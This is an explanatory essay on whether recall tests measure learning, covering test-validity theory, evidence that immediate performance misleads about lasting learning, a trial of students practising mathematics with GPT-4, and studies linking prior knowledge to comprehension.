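# Is recalling facts a valid measure of learning? Testing students and judging AI systems

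## What do recall, understanding, learning and test validity mean?

Recall tests ask people to reproduce facts from memory, such as dates, definitions and formulas. Schools use them to judge whether pupils have learned a subject because they cost little and give much the same result whoever marks them. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) judge their systems with similar sets of questions. In both settings, people treat a score as evidence of something broader than the ability to answer those particular questions. Researchers in educational and psychological testing have spent decades working out when a score supports such a conclusion, and most of the vocabulary for discussing this comes from them.

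A physics student can recite Newton's second law: the net force on an object equals its mass times its acceleration. A teacher throws a ball straight up and asks what forces act on it halfway to the top. The student names gravity, pulling down, and "the force of the throw", pushing up. But once the ball has left the hand, only gravity and a little air resistance act on it. The law should have made the student doubt the answer, because a net upward force would make the rising ball speed up, and it is slowing down.

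In 1982 John Clement reported that up to three quarters of university students made this mistake after a mechanics course, drawing an upward force on a tossed coin. That figure may not hold today. Robertson, Goodhew, Heron and colleagues (2022), in *Impetus-Force-Like Drawings May Be Less Common Than You Think*, put a slightly modified version of the question to 644 US students who had already studied forces. These students drew the upward force less often than Clement's had, at rates that varied between groups. The researchers could not tell why, though all the courses drew on research into how students misunderstand physics.

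More advanced students can show the same gap. *Force Concept Inventory* (Hestenes, Wells and Swackhamer, 1992) describes interviews with 16 physics graduate students, of whom only two understood why things float. A third of the others could state Archimedes' principle but did not know that the upward force comes from a difference in pressure. Students can also use a law in calculations without understanding it. In Harvard Magazine's *Eric Mazur on new interactive teaching techniques*, Mazur, a Harvard physicist, describes undergraduates who could recite Newton's third law and use it in numerical problems. Many still insisted that in a collision a heavy truck pushes harder on a light car than the car pushes back.

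### Basic terms

The student who recites the law is using rote recall, which means reproducing stored information in roughly the form in which one met it, whether or not one understands it. A professor who recites the law produces the same words, so a listener cannot tell from the recitation alone which of the two understands it. Understanding means being able to explain an idea, draw inferences from it and apply it to cases one was not taught, such as the thrown ball.

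Learning is a lasting change in knowledge or skill that supports later retention and transfer. Transfer means using what one learned on a different task or in a different setting. If the student still knows the formula next month, the student has learned something, though much less than the course intended. Performance is what a learner does on a given occasion. A teacher can observe performance but has to infer learning from it.

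The teacher wants to know how well the student grasps mechanics, which nobody can observe directly. Psychologists use the word "construct" for the unobserved attribute that a test is meant to measure. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the paper that made the idea standard, defined a construct as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The recitation is a proxy, something the teacher measures in place of the construct.

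Reliability is how consistent scores are across repetitions, questions or markers. Classical test theory, the older statistical framework for test scores, treats each score X as a stable part T plus a random error E. It defines reliability as the share of the variation in people's scores that comes from T, or Var(T)/Var(X). A ratio close to 1 means the test measures something consistently, but not necessarily what it was meant to measure.

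Validity is how well evidence and theory support a given interpretation of a test score for a proposed use. *Evaluating test validity* (Shepard, 2016) quotes this definition from the joint *Standards* of the three main US professional bodies in education, psychology and measurement. Under this definition, the same answer can be good evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another. For example, correctly reciting Newton's second law is strong evidence that a student knows its wording but very little evidence that the student understands forces.

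### Bloom's levels

Teachers often sort test questions with Bloom's taxonomy, a scheme that Benjamin Bloom, an examiner at the University of Chicago, published with colleagues in 1956. Krathwohl, who worked on both the original and its revision, writes in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy* (2002) that Bloom hoped universities would exchange test questions to reduce the work of preparing their annual examinations. The original levels were knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. The 2001 revision renamed and partly reordered them as remember, understand, apply, analyze, evaluate and create.

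Rote recall falls under "remember" in Bloom's taxonomy. Understanding, as defined above, is broader than Bloom's second level because it includes applying an idea. The everyday word is broader still. Krathwohl notes that teachers who want students to "really" understand may mean anything from comprehension to synthesis.

The order of the levels is a way of classifying goals, not a finding about how people learn. The 1956 group assumed that mastery of each level required mastery of the one below. The revisers relaxed this assumption and let the levels overlap, because explaining something ("understand") can be harder than carrying out a familiar procedure ("apply"). The scheme also doesn't establish that pupils must learn facts before they reason with them. In the experiments in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy* (Agarwal, 2019), quizzes on facts alone did not improve results on higher-order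 questions. The taxonomy is useful for showing a teacher what a test contains. Krathwohl reports that sorting real objectives and test questions by level has almost always revealed a heavy emphasis on recognition and recall.

### The case for recall tests

Defenders of recall tests can accept that reciting differs from understanding and still argue that thinking depends on facts. A pupil who does not know that the French Revolution came before Napoleon's empire cannot ask whether one led to the other. A College of Charleston teaching blog quotes the cognitive psychologist Daniel Willingham: "Thinking well requires knowing facts". If so, a pupil who fails a fact test probably cannot reason well about the subject either, which makes a low score informative even if a high score does not show whether the pupil understands.

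The other arguments for testing recall are practical. In ten minutes a class can answer twenty short questions from across the syllabus, while an essay takes an hour and covers one topic, which a given pupil may happen to have revised. Markers will agree on whether "1789" is correct but may well disagree about an essay, in which a fluent writer can hide thin knowledge. Defenders add that pupils who score well on facts tend to score well on other measures of achievement too, so a short factual test may rank a class much as a longer one would.

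When a test is used only for prediction, it hardly matters whether it measures understanding. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but whose block test may predict something the employer does care about. A college could similarly use a vocabulary test to forecast grades, and would need only a correlation that holds among its own applicants. Problems arise when someone reads the forecast as a description of what an applicant can do, or when applicants start preparing for the vocabulary test itself.

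### Two threats to validity

Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, identifies two ways a score can fail to mean what people think it means, and says that both affect every assessment.

Construct underrepresentation means that a test leaves out an important part of the construct it is meant to measure. For example, a mechanics exam that asks students only to state Newton's laws doesn't test whether they can use them. The exam may still be perfectly reliable, and all its questions may be fair ones to ask about mechanics.

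The other is construct-irrelevant variance, in which something other than the construct affects the scores. It can lower them, as when a science test uses prose so difficult that poor readers lose marks. It can also raise them. Messick's examples are a reading-comprehension passage that some pupils already know well and a sight-reading test in which the musician has practised the piece. In both cases the performance is real, but the score is too high as a measure of the skill being tested.

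Whether a skill is irrelevant to a test depends on how one defines the construct. Messick points out that skill in communicating mathematical ideas might be irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but is a proper part of "mathematical power", the broader goal that US mathematics teachers had set in their national standards. The same is true of memory. A test of whether medical students know the bones of the hand is meant to measure their memory for names. But if the test is meant to show whether they can diagnose a fracture they have not seen before, having memorised the answer to that case would make the result invalid.

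### Three accounts of validity

Theorists agree on most of these definitions but disagree about what makes a test valid. Suppose a history teacher gives a quiz on twenty dates and takes the scores as a sign of historical understanding.

Cronbach and Meehl would ask how the scores fit into a web of expected relations, which they called a nomological network. A construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it to other constructs and to observable things. Their example is a test, X, proposed as a measure of proneness to anxiety. Scores on X correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. But X might instead measure academic ambition, which could also explain that correlation. X also correlates .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims.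 Of the two interpretations, only anxiety predicts this whole pattern.

For the dates quiz, the network might include the prediction that scores correlate with marks for essays on the causes of wars, but only weakly with memory for telephone numbers. If scores correlated as strongly with memory for telephone numbers as with essay marks, the teacher would have reason to think the quiz measured memory.

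Correlations of this kind can also set rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test of creativity, with creativity defined as independent of knowledge. If the test correlates .40 with arithmetic knowledge, then at least 16 percent (.40 squared) of the reliable variation in its scores is irrelevant to creativity. If it correlates .60 with a laboratory problem that calls for some creativity, then 36 percent is a tentative lower bound for the relevant part. The relevant part is therefore between 36 and 84 percent, a wide range that they expected further studies to narrow.

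The method requires people to share a theory. If one teacher takes historical understanding to mean a grasp of causes and another takes it to mean a feel for how people in the past thought, the same evidence may convince only one of them. The method is also laborious. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack argues that few researchers have carried it out, so nobody knows the construct validity of many popular measures.

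Messick treated validity as a property of how test scores are interpreted and used, not of the test itself. The same twenty-question quiz could support the conclusion that a pupil knows the main dates but not that the pupil is ready for the advanced class. He also counted the social consequences of testing as part of the evidence for validity. He treated a disadvantage to some pupils as a measurement problem if it arises because the quiz leaves out most of history, but as a matter of social policy if those pupils do know less. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this view into a procedure in which one writes down every claim that leads from the pupil's answers to the conclusion or decision, and then checks whether each claim is plausible.

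Critics find this view of validity too broad. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, argues that it combines two incompatible concerns, what a score means and whether people should use it for a particular purpose. A test could measure reading accurately and still be a bad way to allocate school places.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) returned to a much simpler idea, that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Suppose a pupil spends a weekend with flashcards and goes from 8 correct answers to 18 on a quiz about dates, but understands no better why the events happened. Something other than historical understanding caused the rise. Across the class, quiz scores might still correlate with essay marks, for instance because hard-working pupils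 do well at both, but on the causal account that correlation would not make the quiz a measure of understanding.

Cronbach and Meehl would also want to know about the flashcards, since they regarded experiments that deliberately change scores as stronger evidence than simple retesting. But they accepted a construct if it was useful in a successful theory, while Borsboom and his co-authors require a real attribute that causes differences in scores. That standard is hard to meet for something like historical understanding, which may turn out to be several abilities under one name.

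*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) cites proposals to treat the three accounts as complementary. In these proposals, the network defines the construct, the argument from score to use addresses practical questions, and a causal reading is added where the evidence supports one. Freiesleben prefers the network for AI models, though others may dispute that choice. For a teacher using quizzes, Kane's procedure is the easiest to apply because it shows where an inference is likely to fail.

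### Kane's chain and the dates quiz

Suppose a pupil gets 14 of the 20 dates right and the teacher concludes that the pupil understands history well enough for the advanced class. Kane's scheme divides that conclusion into four inferences.

**Scoring.** The teacher turns the pupil's written answers into a score of 14. This assumes that the answer key is correct and the marking is consistent. Markers may disagree over whether to accept "about 1450" for 1453, but few kinds of test have a stronger first step.

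The teacher **generalises** from a score of 14 out of 20 to the claim that the pupil knows about 70 percent of the dates on the syllabus. This assumes that the twenty questions are a fair sample of those dates. They are not if the teacher went through the same twenty last lesson. If they are a random sample from a long list and the pupil knows 70 percent of it, chance alone will typically move the score by about two marks either way (the square root of 20 × 0.7 × 0.3), or 10 percentage points. With eighty questions, that falls to about 5 points. Short questions are quick to write and answer, so a recall test can include enough of them to make this generalisation strong.

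In **extrapolation**, the teacher moves from a conclusion about knowing dates to one about understanding history. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015), a paper from the British exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, separates the range of tasks that an assessment could reasonably have included from the broader domain beyond it. Generalisation extends a result to other tasks within that range, while extrapolation extends it to the broader domain. The teacher has to assume that pupils who know when things happened can also explain why, weigh one source against another and judge what changed. The quiz doesn't test any of these skills, and flashcards can raise the score without improving them. Adding two hundred more dates would measure more precisely how many dates a pupil knows, but it still wouldn't test these skills.

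This is the link that recall tests support least. It may still hold in a particular school if students who score well on dates there also tend to reason well about history, but the evidence has to come from outside the quiz. Research in physics suggests that assuming the link is risky. According to APM Reports' *The Problem with Lecturing* (2014), David Hestenes and Ibrahim Halloun tested about 1,000 students of seven instructors on basic concepts at the start and end of a semester of introductory physics. Scores rose by only about 14 percent. Most professors at the time examined students on solving problems and did not test the concepts separately. The comparison with the history quiz is loose, because solving problems takes more than reciting dates, but the professors had also assumed that students who did well on the tasks they set understood the subject.

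**Decision.** The teacher uses her judgement of the pupil's understanding to decide whether to give the pupil a place in the advanced class. Even if that judgement is right, she needs a reason to set the pass mark at 14 rather than 12 or 16, and some evidence that pupils above it do better in the advanced class than they would elsewhere. If she had only wanted to decide whether to spend another lesson on dates, she could have gone straight from generalisation to the decision, and the quiz would have been close to ideal.

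A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It bases these predictions on patterns it picked up from its training data, a very large collection of text and other material. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare language models.

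## Why can learning not be observed directly?

Even if every step from the dates quiz to the advanced class is sound, the quiz shows only what the pupil could do on one morning. The pupil will need to retain the knowledge until the advanced class starts next term, and the teacher can't observe retention by watching the pupil answer questions now.

In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) reviewed nearly a century of experiments in which performance during training was a poor guide to what learners kept. They use "performance" for what can be measured during practice or just after it, and note that it fluctuates with temporary conditions such as tiredness. A test a month later is still a performance, so it doesn't show learning directly either, but it is better evidence because most of the temporary help from recent practice has worn off.

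People can therefore know more than they show, and they can also show more than they will keep.

### Learning that does not show

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and C. H. Honzik put three groups of rats through a maze of T-shaped junctions every day for 17 days and counted their errors on the way to a goal box. One group found food in the box every day. Another never found any, and the experimenters lifted those rats out when they arrived. The third group found the box empty until day 11 and found food in it from then on.

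The regularly fed rats made the fewest errors over the 17 days and the never-fed rats made the most. Until day 11, the third group made as many errors as the never-fed rats. Once food appeared, its errors fell almost immediately to about the level of the regularly fed group. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on the data, shows these two groups making the same number of errors on day 12.

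Each rat ran the maze once a day, so a rat in the third group found the food only at the end of its run on day 11 and first had reason to expect a meal on day 12. It can't have learned the whole route from one meal, since the regularly fed rats had needed many more runs to become as accurate as it was on day 12. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had already learned the layout but did not use that knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

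For ten days, an observer could tell almost nothing from the error counts about how much the third group knew. The never-fed rats also improved a little, and a sceptic could argue that escaping from the maze was itself a small reward. That objection matters much less here than in the dispute of the time, which was over whether animals can learn without any reward.

Children also show latent learning. In a 1954 experiment by Stevenson, which Soderstrom and Bjork describe, children as young as three searched among objects for a key that would open a box. Stevenson then asked them to find other objects that had nothing to do with the key. They found these faster if the objects had been in the area they had already explored, though nobody had told them to remember anything.

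A pupil who sees no point in the dates quiz may be in much the same position as the unfed rats. The teacher needs some reason to think the pupil was trying before concluding from a blank answer that the pupil doesn't know a date. AI developers have a related problem, since a model may have abilities that their prompts don't bring out. Tiredness can hide learning too. In 1969 Stelmach had two groups practise climbing a ladder, one with little rest between attempts and one with plenty. The group with little rest climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up on a later test.

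Full marks can also hide learning. In 1929 Krueger asked two groups to study lists of words until they could recall every word. One group stopped there, while the other continued until it had done twice as many study trials, which psychologists call 100 percent overlearning. Both groups would have got full marks on a test at the end of the session, so that test would not have shown any effect of the extra study. But when Krueger tested them between 1 and 28 days later, the group that had continued remembered more.

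*The Effect of Overlearning on Long-Term Retention* (Rohrer, Taylor and colleagues, 2005) examined how long such an advantage lasts. The researchers gave 130 students ten pairs of cities and countries to learn, such as Talara and Peru. After reading the list once, some students went through it five times and others twenty times, each time trying to recall the countries and then seeing the answers. Separate groups took a test one, three or nine weeks later.

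| When the students took the test | Five rounds | Twenty rounds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last round of study | 85% | 97% | 12 |
| One week later | 31% | 70% | 39 |
| Nine weeks later | 17% | 24% | 7 |

The gap at nine weeks was small enough to be due to chance. A teacher who tested these students at the end of the session would have thought the extra fifteen rounds helped modestly. A teacher who tested them after a week would have thought the rounds helped a great deal, and one who waited nine weeks would have thought they helped little. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of overlearning, because most of the students who did five rounds never managed more than one perfect round. Part of the measured benefit therefore came from learning the list properly in the first place.

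### Good performance that does not last

Intensive practice can make people look as if they are learning faster than they are. The best-known example comes from the British postal service, which needed to teach up to 10,000 workers to type postcodes and wanted to know how to schedule the training. Nebel (2018), in *Spaced Practice for Skill Learning*, describes how Baddeley and Longman trained 72 postal workers on four schedules, with sessions of one or two hours held once or twice a day. Sixty hours of training took 60 working days at one hour a day and 15 at four hours a day.

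The workers who practised for one hour a day needed far fewer hours to learn the keyboard. According to Nebel, the slowest of them took two hours less than the fastest of the four-hour group. Mempowered's *Spacing your learning*, which draws on one of Baddeley's books, reports that 55 hours of training at one hour a day achieved as much as 80 hours at four hours a day. Baddeley and Longman retested the workers after one, three or nine months. Typing speeds had fallen by about 30 percent, and the four-hour group still did worst.

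A manager who compared the schedules by how many weeks they took would have preferred the four-hour one. At five days a week, 55 hours of training take 11 weeks at one hour a day, while 80 hours take four weeks at four hours a day. After three weeks, the four-hour group would have been typing better than the one-hour group. Soderstrom and Bjork report that the one-hour group was less satisfied with the training because its members felt they were falling behind.

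The four-hour group did learn to type, but its results show that the group ahead on a given date can be the one that gets less from each hour of practice and later retains less. Other experiments give a cleaner comparison because they hold the total amount of practice equal. Bloom and Shuell (1981) had high-school students learn French vocabulary either for 30 minutes on one day or for 10 minutes on each of three days. The two groups did almost equally well on a test straight afterwards, but a week later the students who had spread out their study remembered more.

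In an experiment by Rohrer and Taylor (2007), students learned to calculate the volumes of four kinds of solid. Some did all the problems on one solid before moving to the next, and others did the same problems in mixed order. The first group solved more problems during practice, but the mixed-order group solved more on a test a week later. One likely reason is that students working on one solid at a time already knew which formula to use, while those with mixed problems had to choose the formula each time, as they did on the test.

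Spacing does not help with everything. Lintern (2009), in *The Mystery of Distributed Learning*, reviewed studies of practical skills and found mixed results. Military trainees who practised Morse code for four hours a day were as good after five weeks as those who practised for seven hours a day, with only about 60 percent of the practice. But student pilots learned a 16-step procedure for starting an aircraft in fewer attempts when they did most of their practice in one session on a simulator, and archery students did better with four lessons a week than with two. Lintern notes that none of these studies reported controlling what people did between sessions. The Morse trainees, for example, may well have practised with each other in the evenings.

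These experiments compare ways of practising. They don't show that, among pupils taught the same lesson, those who do best at the end will no longer do best a month later. Pan and Bjork go further in *Acquiring an Accurate Mental Model of Human Learning*, claiming that current performance and long-term retention are often uncorrelated in people and sometimes negatively correlated. That is plausible when some pupils in a class cram and others study steadily. Where pupils have studied in similar ways, an immediate quiz may still rank them fairly well, but it is a much worse guide to which teaching method works better.

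### Storage strength and retrieval strength

In 1992 Robert and Elizabeth Bjork explained results like these with their "new theory of disuse", in which every memory has two strengths. Storage strength is how firmly the memory is connected to other things the person knows. Retrieval strength is how easily the person can bring it to mind at the moment, given the cues available.

A pupil who has just read a list of dates outside the classroom has high retrieval strength for them but probably little storage strength. The name of a teacher from ten years ago may have low retrieval strength but high storage strength. It won't come to mind until someone mentions the school, but then it returns easily.

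In Pan and Bjork's account, what a person can do at a given moment depends only on retrieval strength. Studying a fact, or successfully recalling it, increases both retrieval strength and storage strength. Retrieval strength increases more if storage strength is already high, but storage strength increases less if retrieval strength is already high.

This last assumption explains why spacing helps. Someone who sees a French word twice within a minute still has it in mind the second time, so the repetition adds little storage strength. By the next day the word is harder to recall, so the same repetition adds more. The assumption also fits the results of the students who went through the list of cities twenty times. Once they could name every country, further rounds in the same session did little to improve what they remembered nine weeks later.

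When a test immediately follows a lesson, retrieval strength is high for nearly everything taught, including material with very little storage strength. Retrieval strength falls more slowly when storage strength is high, so over the following weeks the weakly stored material becomes inaccessible sooner. A later test still measures retrieval strength, but by then retrieval strength depends much more on storage strength.

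The surroundings of a lesson also act as cues. Smith, Glenberg and Bjork (1978) had students study a list of 40 words twice, three hours apart, and then tested everyone in a room that was new to them. Students who studied in two different rooms recalled about 21 percent more words than those who used the same room both times. A quiz in the usual classroom, with the teacher's usual wording, gives pupils cues they won't have elsewhere.

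Storage strength is itself a construct, and the theory assumes that it never declines. That assumption seems hard to refute, because low retrieval strength can explain any failure to remember. But the distinction between learning and performance doesn't depend on this theory. The leading learning theorists of the 1930s to the 1950s disagreed about much, but they all distinguished between what an animal or person does now and a more lasting capacity to do it.

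### Can learners tell how much they have learned?

Teachers can't see learning, and asking learners about it may not be reliable either. When McCabe surveyed undergraduates in 2011, about 93 percent wrongly judged massed study to be more effective than spaced study.

Experience doesn't always correct the mistake. Kornell and Bjork (2008) showed people paintings by several artists, either one artist at a time or mixed together, and then asked them who had painted some new pictures. People did better after seeing the artists mixed together. But when the researchers asked them after the test which arrangement had helped more, a large majority chose seeing one artist at a time.

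People also fail to allow for forgetting. Koriat and colleagues (2004) had three groups study word pairs and predict how many they would remember on a test given immediately, the next day or a week later, with a different delay for each group. The groups made about the same predictions, but actual recall fell sharply with the delay.

The usual explanation is that people judge their learning by how easy it feels. In an experiment by Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998), people answered general-knowledge questions and then predicted which of their answers they would be able to recall later. They were most confident about the answers that had come to them fastest, but they were more likely to recall the ones that had taken longer to find.

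Some early studies found that people predicted their own recall of word pairs fairly well, and McCabe found that a course on cognition or direct teaching about study methods reduced the misconceptions. But a pupil who has just had an easy hour of practice is likely to overestimate how much they will remember. Self-reports are therefore least reliable in the same situation where an immediate test is most misleading.

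### Schoolwork with a chatbot

Chatbots have made this problem much more urgent. A pupil can now hand in good work done mostly by a language model, so the work may show little about even the pupil's current ability.

Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested the effect in a randomised trial with nearly 1,000 students at a large high school in Turkey. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* reports that in autumn 2023, about fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 had four 90-minute mathematics sessions, on topics that made up about 15 percent of the term's curriculum. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another could also use GPT Base, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 model and worked like the ordinary ChatGPT of the time. A third group had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but, according to Knowledge at Wharton, included input from teachers and gave hints instead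 of answers.

Students with GPT Base scored higher in practice than students without a chatbot, but 17 percent lower in the exam that followed, which everyone took without AI. Students with GPT Tutor did about as well in the exam as those who had practised with textbooks alone, so the hints largely prevented the harm but didn't raise exam scores.

The chat records suggest why. *The Wrong Test* (Cardoso-Silva, 2026), an essay by a data science lecturer at the London School of Economics, reports that students asked for the answer at least once in 95 percent of GPT Base conversations. GPT-4 solved only 51 percent of the problems correctly, making logical errors on 42 percent and arithmetical errors on 8 percent. Arithmetical errors are easier to spot, so students who were checking its work should have caught more of them, but both kinds of error lowered practice scores by similar amounts. Cardoso-Silva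 infers that students were copying the answers without evaluating them. The students also did not report feeling that they had learned less.

This is strong evidence about that school and those sessions, because the chatbot was assigned at random and nobody could use it in the exam. It can't show what a year of use would do. The error rates are also out of date, since chatbots are now far better at school mathematics. If students still copy, better answers would raise their practice scores without teaching them more, making those scores even less informative about learning.

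A much larger body of research seems to point the other way. Deng and colleagues (2025) pooled the results of 69 experiments in a meta-analysis to estimate ChatGPT's overall effect. They found that students who used ChatGPT performed better academically, were more motivated and did better on tasks that required higher-order thinking, with less mental effort.

Cardoso-Silva notes that 51 of these studies contributed to the estimate for academic performance. Nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, only nine clearly prohibited it, and 33 did not report whether they allowed it. Yan and colleagues (2025) object that the gains may reflect the quality of ChatGPT's output rather than what students learned. Some of the 33 studies may well have banned ChatGPT without reporting it, so the objection doesn't prove that students learned nothing. But an average over all 51 does not isolate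 the effect on learning. An estimate from the nine studies that banned ChatGPT would be more useful, though much less precise.

Studies that measure both performance and learning tend to find a gap between them. In an experiment by Fan and colleagues (2025), students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays than students who worked alone or had help from a human writing expert. But they did no better on a knowledge test or on another task the same day. Akgun and Toker (2025) found that an early advantage for students who used AI had disappeared three weeks later. In a study by Darvishi and colleagues (2024), students who had relied on AI produced worse work after it was taken away than students who had never used it.

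Taking the chatbot away is artificial for some purposes, since these students will have chatbots for the rest of their lives. An employer who wants good reports may not care how much of each report the software wrote, but a mathematics teacher usually cares how much of the work the student did, because next year's course assumes that the student can do this year's algebra.

Cardoso-Silva has a more basic worry, drawn from Bransford and Schwartz (1999), about tests that students take alone and without resources. Bransford and Schwartz asked ten- and eleven-year-olds and college students to devise a recovery plan for bald eagles. Neither group produced an adequate plan, so an ordinary test would have failed both. But when asked what they would need to find out, the children asked about individual eagles, such as how big they are, while the college students asked about ecosystems, past threats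 to the species and what kinds of specialist the plan would need. Bransford and Schwartz concluded that education can prepare people to learn new things even when it doesn't yet let them solve the problem alone.

This is a fair criticism of relying on a single solo test, which may miss some of what a student has gained. But the college students were also several years older, so the example doesn't show that schooling caused the difference. It suggests giving students resources and watching how they use them, which takes far more of a teacher's time than marking a finished answer. It doesn't strengthen the case for grading work that a chatbot helped with.

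### Delay, aids, new tasks and a baseline

To find out whether her lessons taught anything lasting, the history teacher could start by testing the class before she teaches it. A pupil who goes from 4 right answers out of 20 to 14 has probably learned something. One who goes from 13 to 14 may not have, because the chance choice of questions shifts each score by about two marks and the difference between two scores by nearly three (the square root of 2² + 2²). The two quizzes should use different questions of similar difficulty, or some pupils will remember the answers from the first one. Even a large gain might come from books or films rather than the lessons, so she would also need to test a comparable class that had not yet had them. In the Turkish trial, the GPT Base group's exam scores looked poor only when compared with those of students who had practised without GPT Base.

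She should then wait before giving the second quiz. The right delay depends on what she wants to claim. If the advanced class starts in nine weeks, a test after one week could be badly misleading, as it would have been for the students who learned the cities. During a longer wait, however, some pupils will revise and others won't.

If a teacher's claim is about what pupils can do alone, they should take the test without notes or a chatbot. If it is about how well they work with a chatbot, she should allow one, but she would also need to see what the chatbot produces without them. Otherwise she can't tell whether a pupil improved the chatbot's answer or just handed it in.

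If the teacher tested the pupil on the same twenty dates two months later, a good score would show only that the pupil had retained them. To test for transfer, she has to set something new, such as a source from the period that the pupil has never seen. Van Merriënboer and colleagues (1997) tested transfer in people learning to find faults in a simulated chemical plant. Those who practised on highly varied problems made more errors during training than those who practised on similar ones, but solved more of the new problems that everyone was given afterwards.

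All this takes time, and for many everyday decisions it isn't worth it. If a teacher only wants to know what to go over again tomorrow, a five-minute quiz at the end of the lesson is usually enough.

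## How closely do recall and understanding go together?

Recall and understanding tend to go together, but in some subjects many students have one without much of the other. When a five-minute quiz shows the history teacher which pupils can recall the dates today, she may hope that the same pupils best understand why things happened, since people who know many facts about a subject have usually spent a lot of time on it.

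### Knowing about baseball

Recht and Leslie (1988), in *Effect of Prior Knowledge on Good and Poor Readers' Memory of Text*, examined how much it helps children to know about a subject when they read a text about it. They gave all 624 pupils at a US middle school a multiple-choice test on baseball. They then chose 64 pupils in four groups of 16, one for each combination of high or low baseball knowledge and high or low reading comprehension. High meant a test score above the 70th percentile, and low meant one below the 30th.

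Each pupil read a 625-word account of half an inning (one team's turn at batting), divided into five parts. After each part, the pupil moved wooden players around a model field to show what had happened and then described it aloud. At the end, the pupil summarised the whole passage.

| Group | Correct moves (out of 40) | Ideas retold (out of 197) | Ideas in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good readers who knew baseball | 31.4 | 131.5 | 35.3 |
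| Poor readers who knew baseball | 27.5 | 113.8 | 30.4 |
| Good readers who didn't | 18.8 | 68.4 | 14.5 |
| Poor readers who didn't | 13.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |

Poor readers who knew baseball did far better than good readers who didn't. Most of the measures tested memory of the passage, but moving the players also required pupils to work out who went where. A short test of baseball knowledge had therefore identified the pupils who could best follow the description of a game they had never seen.

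Popular accounts often add that reading ability made no difference. The US public broadcaster KQED, for example, says pupils who knew a lot about baseball "all did well", whether they were good or bad readers. *Some context on context* (2020), an essay on a reading researcher's website, says the study is famous for this surprising result, which seems to support the idea that readers can guess their way through a text without looking closely at the words.

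The table doesn't support so strong a claim. Among pupils with similar knowledge, the good readers retold about 19 more ideas on average. That difference is 2.7 times the standard error implied by the paper's figures, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Recht and Leslie reported no significant effect of reading ability because they tested all eight measures together, and the combined result was not significant. They also made the reading fairly easy. The passage was at the level of ten- or eleven-year-olds, pupils could ask about unfamiliar words, and the researchers left out poor readers with very weak vocabularies. Even so, the gap between the high- and low-knowledge groups was more than three times the gap between good and poor readers.

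The design also makes the link between knowledge and comprehension look stronger than it would in an ordinary class. Recht and Leslie chose pupils from the two ends of the range and left out those in the middle, whose scores are harder to tell apart.

Research on experts also links recall to understanding. Recht and Leslie describe an experiment by Chase and Simon (1973) in which chess players looked at a mid-game position for five seconds and then tried to rebuild it on an empty board. Experts did much better than novices, but most of that advantage disappeared when the pieces stood in random positions. The experts remembered real positions well because they could see how the pieces worked together, so in this case good recall was largely a result of understanding.

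The British psychologist Charles Spearman reported in 1904 that pupils who ranked high in one school subject tended to rank high in others. Scores on tests of facts and tests of reasoning should therefore correlate positively, and the cause could be ability or hard work that helps with both.

### Is understanding a kind of memory?

Some writers argue that understanding is a kind of memory. Skycak, in *Learning is Memory*, defines it as "memory that is well-connected and deeply ingrained". On this view, someone who understands the French Revolution has stored the facts, links that group them, links between the groups, and procedures for using all of it. Someone who has "just memorised" the subject hasn't stored enough. Skycak also considers the objection that memory can't produce new ideas. He replies that people find new ideas by combining things they already know, and that skill at doing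 this is also stored in memory.

This may well be right about the brain, since whatever a person understands must be stored somewhere. But the dates quiz still doesn't test understanding. Its twenty separate questions test the facts and very little of how they are linked, so a pupil who has stored only the facts can get full marks.

Frederick Hess argues more modestly in Education Next's *The False Dichotomy Between Memorization and Conceptual Understanding* that people can hold only a little in working memory, which holds what they are thinking about at the moment. A pupil who has to stop and work out what a noun is will therefore struggle to learn how to write a paragraph. Hess also gives the example of a kindergarten child who used memorised knowledge in a setting nobody had prepared him for. The child saw a map of Iraq on the news in 2003, recognised the Fertile Crescent from his lessons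 and asked whether anyone was protecting the "old things" there.

That is only an anecdote, but the argument about working memory is plausible. On that argument, understanding requires memorised facts, but recalling them isn't necessarily a sign of understanding. Hess also mentions research in which experts training novices left out 70 percent or more of what the task required. People who can do something very well may therefore do badly on a test that asks them to list the steps.

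Students may also memorise something in order to understand it. In the 1990s, education researchers tried to explain why students in Hong Kong and mainland China, whom Western teachers often described as rote learners, did well on demanding tests. Ference Marton and his colleagues interviewed Chinese teachers, who distinguished mechanical memorising from memorising that deepens understanding, in which a student goes over a text repeatedly and looks for something new each time. David Kember described students who intended both to memorise and to understand. Interviews can't show how well this works, but they are a good reason not to assume that a student who recites a passage hasn't thought about it.

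### The Force Concept Inventory

The collision between the truck and the car comes from the Force Concept Inventory, the test of about thirty multiple-choice questions that Hestenes and colleagues published in 1992. The question describes a head-on collision between a large truck and a small car and offers five answers:

- the truck exerts a greater force on the car than the car exerts on the truck
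- the car exerts the greater force
- neither exerts a force, and the car gets smashed because it is in the way
- the truck exerts a force on the car, but the car exerts none on the truck
- each exerts the same force on the other

The last answer is correct because, by Newton's third law, two objects always push on each other equally hard. The car comes off worse because the same force changes the motion of a lighter object more.

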